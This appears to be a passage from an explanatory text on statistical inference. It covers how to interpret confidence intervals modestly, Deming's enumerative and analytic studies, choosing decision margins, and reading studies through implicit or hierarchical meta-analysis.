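Amrhein and colleagues also point out that an interval's edge is not a sharp boundary, because the data provide only about as much evidence against a value at the edge as four heads in a row provide against a fair coin. One of their examples is a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in children. The estimated rate of autism was 1.61 times as high after exposure, with an interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just included 1, the original researchers reported no association. Amrhein and colleagues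 say the researchers should have reported that the data were compatible with anything from essentially no association to a fairly strong one.

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming had drawn a related distinction decades earlier. An *enumerative* study describes a fixed population, while an *analytic* study guides action on the process that will produce future cases. A question is enumerative if a complete count would settle it. For example, the 1973 data on all 82 American law schools are enough to answer the enumerative question of how test scores and grades were related that year. But an admissions office that wants to know how useful the test will be next year has an analytic question, which those data can't settle. Deming held that statistical formulas can't measure this additional uncertainty, so people have to judge from their knowledge of the subject whether future conditions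 will be similar.

An ordinary standard error suits an enumerative study with a random sample. Most experiments are analytic, because researchers want to know what a drug or a teaching method will do in the future. In Deming's view, the interval from such an experiment covers only part of the uncertainty, however large the sample.

Morey (2023), in *There is no such thing as "statistical inference"*, agrees that inferential statistics shouldn't dominate the interpretation of scientific data, but denies that they are merely descriptive and values them as a way to introduce scepticism into scientific reasoning.

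### What a decision requires

The modest reading is accurate, but users still need to know how much margin to allow. Suppose an engineer has to set an oven just hot enough to melt the compound, and the oven's temperature display is accurate. The laboratory reports a melting point of 80.5 ± 0.2 degrees, assuming no offset. In case C, an engineer who adds a margin of 0.2 degrees will set the oven too low about 35% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a margin of 1.0 degrees. Choosing a margin requires a forecast of how large the laboratory's error might be. If the laboratory doesn't provide one, the engineer has to guess, and probably knows less about the thermometer than the staff do.

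Amrhein and colleagues accept that people have to make decisions, and advise them to weigh costs and benefits and to rely on accumulated knowledge instead of single studies. They allow that one study may decide the matter when the other evidence is unclear. The advice is sensible, but anyone setting a margin for the oven still has to estimate how much results vary between laboratories and whether the laboratories share a bias.

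Their criticism applies to widened intervals too. The interval of plus or minus 1.0 also describes how data and assumptions fit together, with an extra assumption about the offsets. The laboratory can therefore both widen its interval and read it modestly. It can report plus or minus 0.2 as the range compatible with its readings if the thermometer is accurate, plus or minus 1.0 for the true melting point if its offset is typical of earlier laboratories, and plus or minus 1.4 for the next laboratory's result. It should also say how many laboratories the 0.5 comes from. If there are no comparable laboratories, only the first figure has any support, and an invented variance would make the others look more reliable than they are.

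### Reading each study alongside others

Gelman (2014), in *Statistics and the crisis of scientific replication*, takes a position between these two. He suggests that researchers may need to consider each study "in the context of an implicit meta-analysis", as one of many studies of similar effects, even if nobody has formally combined them. He would do this with informative priors and models in which effects vary.

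Suppose a new experiment finds an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, so the ordinary interval runs from 0.11 to 0.69. If the true effects in similar experiments average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the new result and the earlier knowledge are equally precise, so the combined estimate is halfway between them, at 0.25, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.46. This interval is narrower and closer to zero than the original, whereas a random-effects calculation would have widened the original without moving it.

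Reading intervals more modestly matters most in small, noisy studies. Gelman gives an example in which a study has only a 6% chance of reaching significance. If it does, its estimate is at least nine times too large and has a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction. Widening the interval would still leave it centered far from the true value. Gelman also doubts that replacing *p*-values with intervals or Bayesian measures of evidence would help much if journals still used the replacements to decide what to publish.

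The analyst still has to choose the comparison group. If similar effects averaged 0.30 instead of 0.10, the combined estimate would be 0.35. If the average comes from published studies, selective publication may have inflated it. Gelman concedes that these steps won't be easy, because researchers are used to interpreting each study on its own.

In October 2026, Alongi and colleagues proposed making the comparison explicit with a single hierarchical model. In this model, each study has its own effect, and these effects vary around a shared one. The analyst sets a threshold for an effect large enough to matter and uses the model to answer four questions:

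- Do the effects in the individual studies agree with one another?
- Do they agree with the shared effect?
- Does the effect in one study match a prediction from the others?
- Is the shared effect large enough to matter?

The answers are probabilities, not verdicts of success or failure. In their example of two research topics with two studies each, the threshold is 0.1:

| Probability that the effect is above 0.1 | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
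|---|---|---|
| In the first study | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| In the second study | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Shared effect | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A meta-analysis that reported only the shared effect would make the two topics look alike, while a comparison of the studies would suggest that only the second topic's finding had replicated. Both results together show that the average effect is about equally well supported in the two topics, but that the studies in the first topic disagree. That disagreement may only mean the first topic's second study was too noisy, so a further study would be worth running.

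The model can also predict the effect in a new study. A low probability of a relevant effect may mean there are too few studies so far, in which case more would help. But if the effect itself varies between settings, further studies will only measure that variation more precisely.

Pawel and Held earlier modeled one original study and one replication. They fixed the between-study variance at a default value and tested how much the results changed with other values. Alongi and colleagues instead give this variance a prior distribution, so their results reflect uncertainty about it. But the results depend heavily on the prior, as in any analysis of two studies.

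In their main application, they study how a genetic variant affects the activity of one gene in three ancestry groups of 78, 531 and 19 people. With only three groups, they base the starting distributions on a better source, many other pairs of variants and genes that work in a similar way. Geneticists have many such pairs to draw on, but a psychologist with a new type of experiment usually has no comparable data and has to rely more on judgement.

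Even a good pool of studies doesn't remove an error common to all of them, because that error becomes part of the estimated shared effect.
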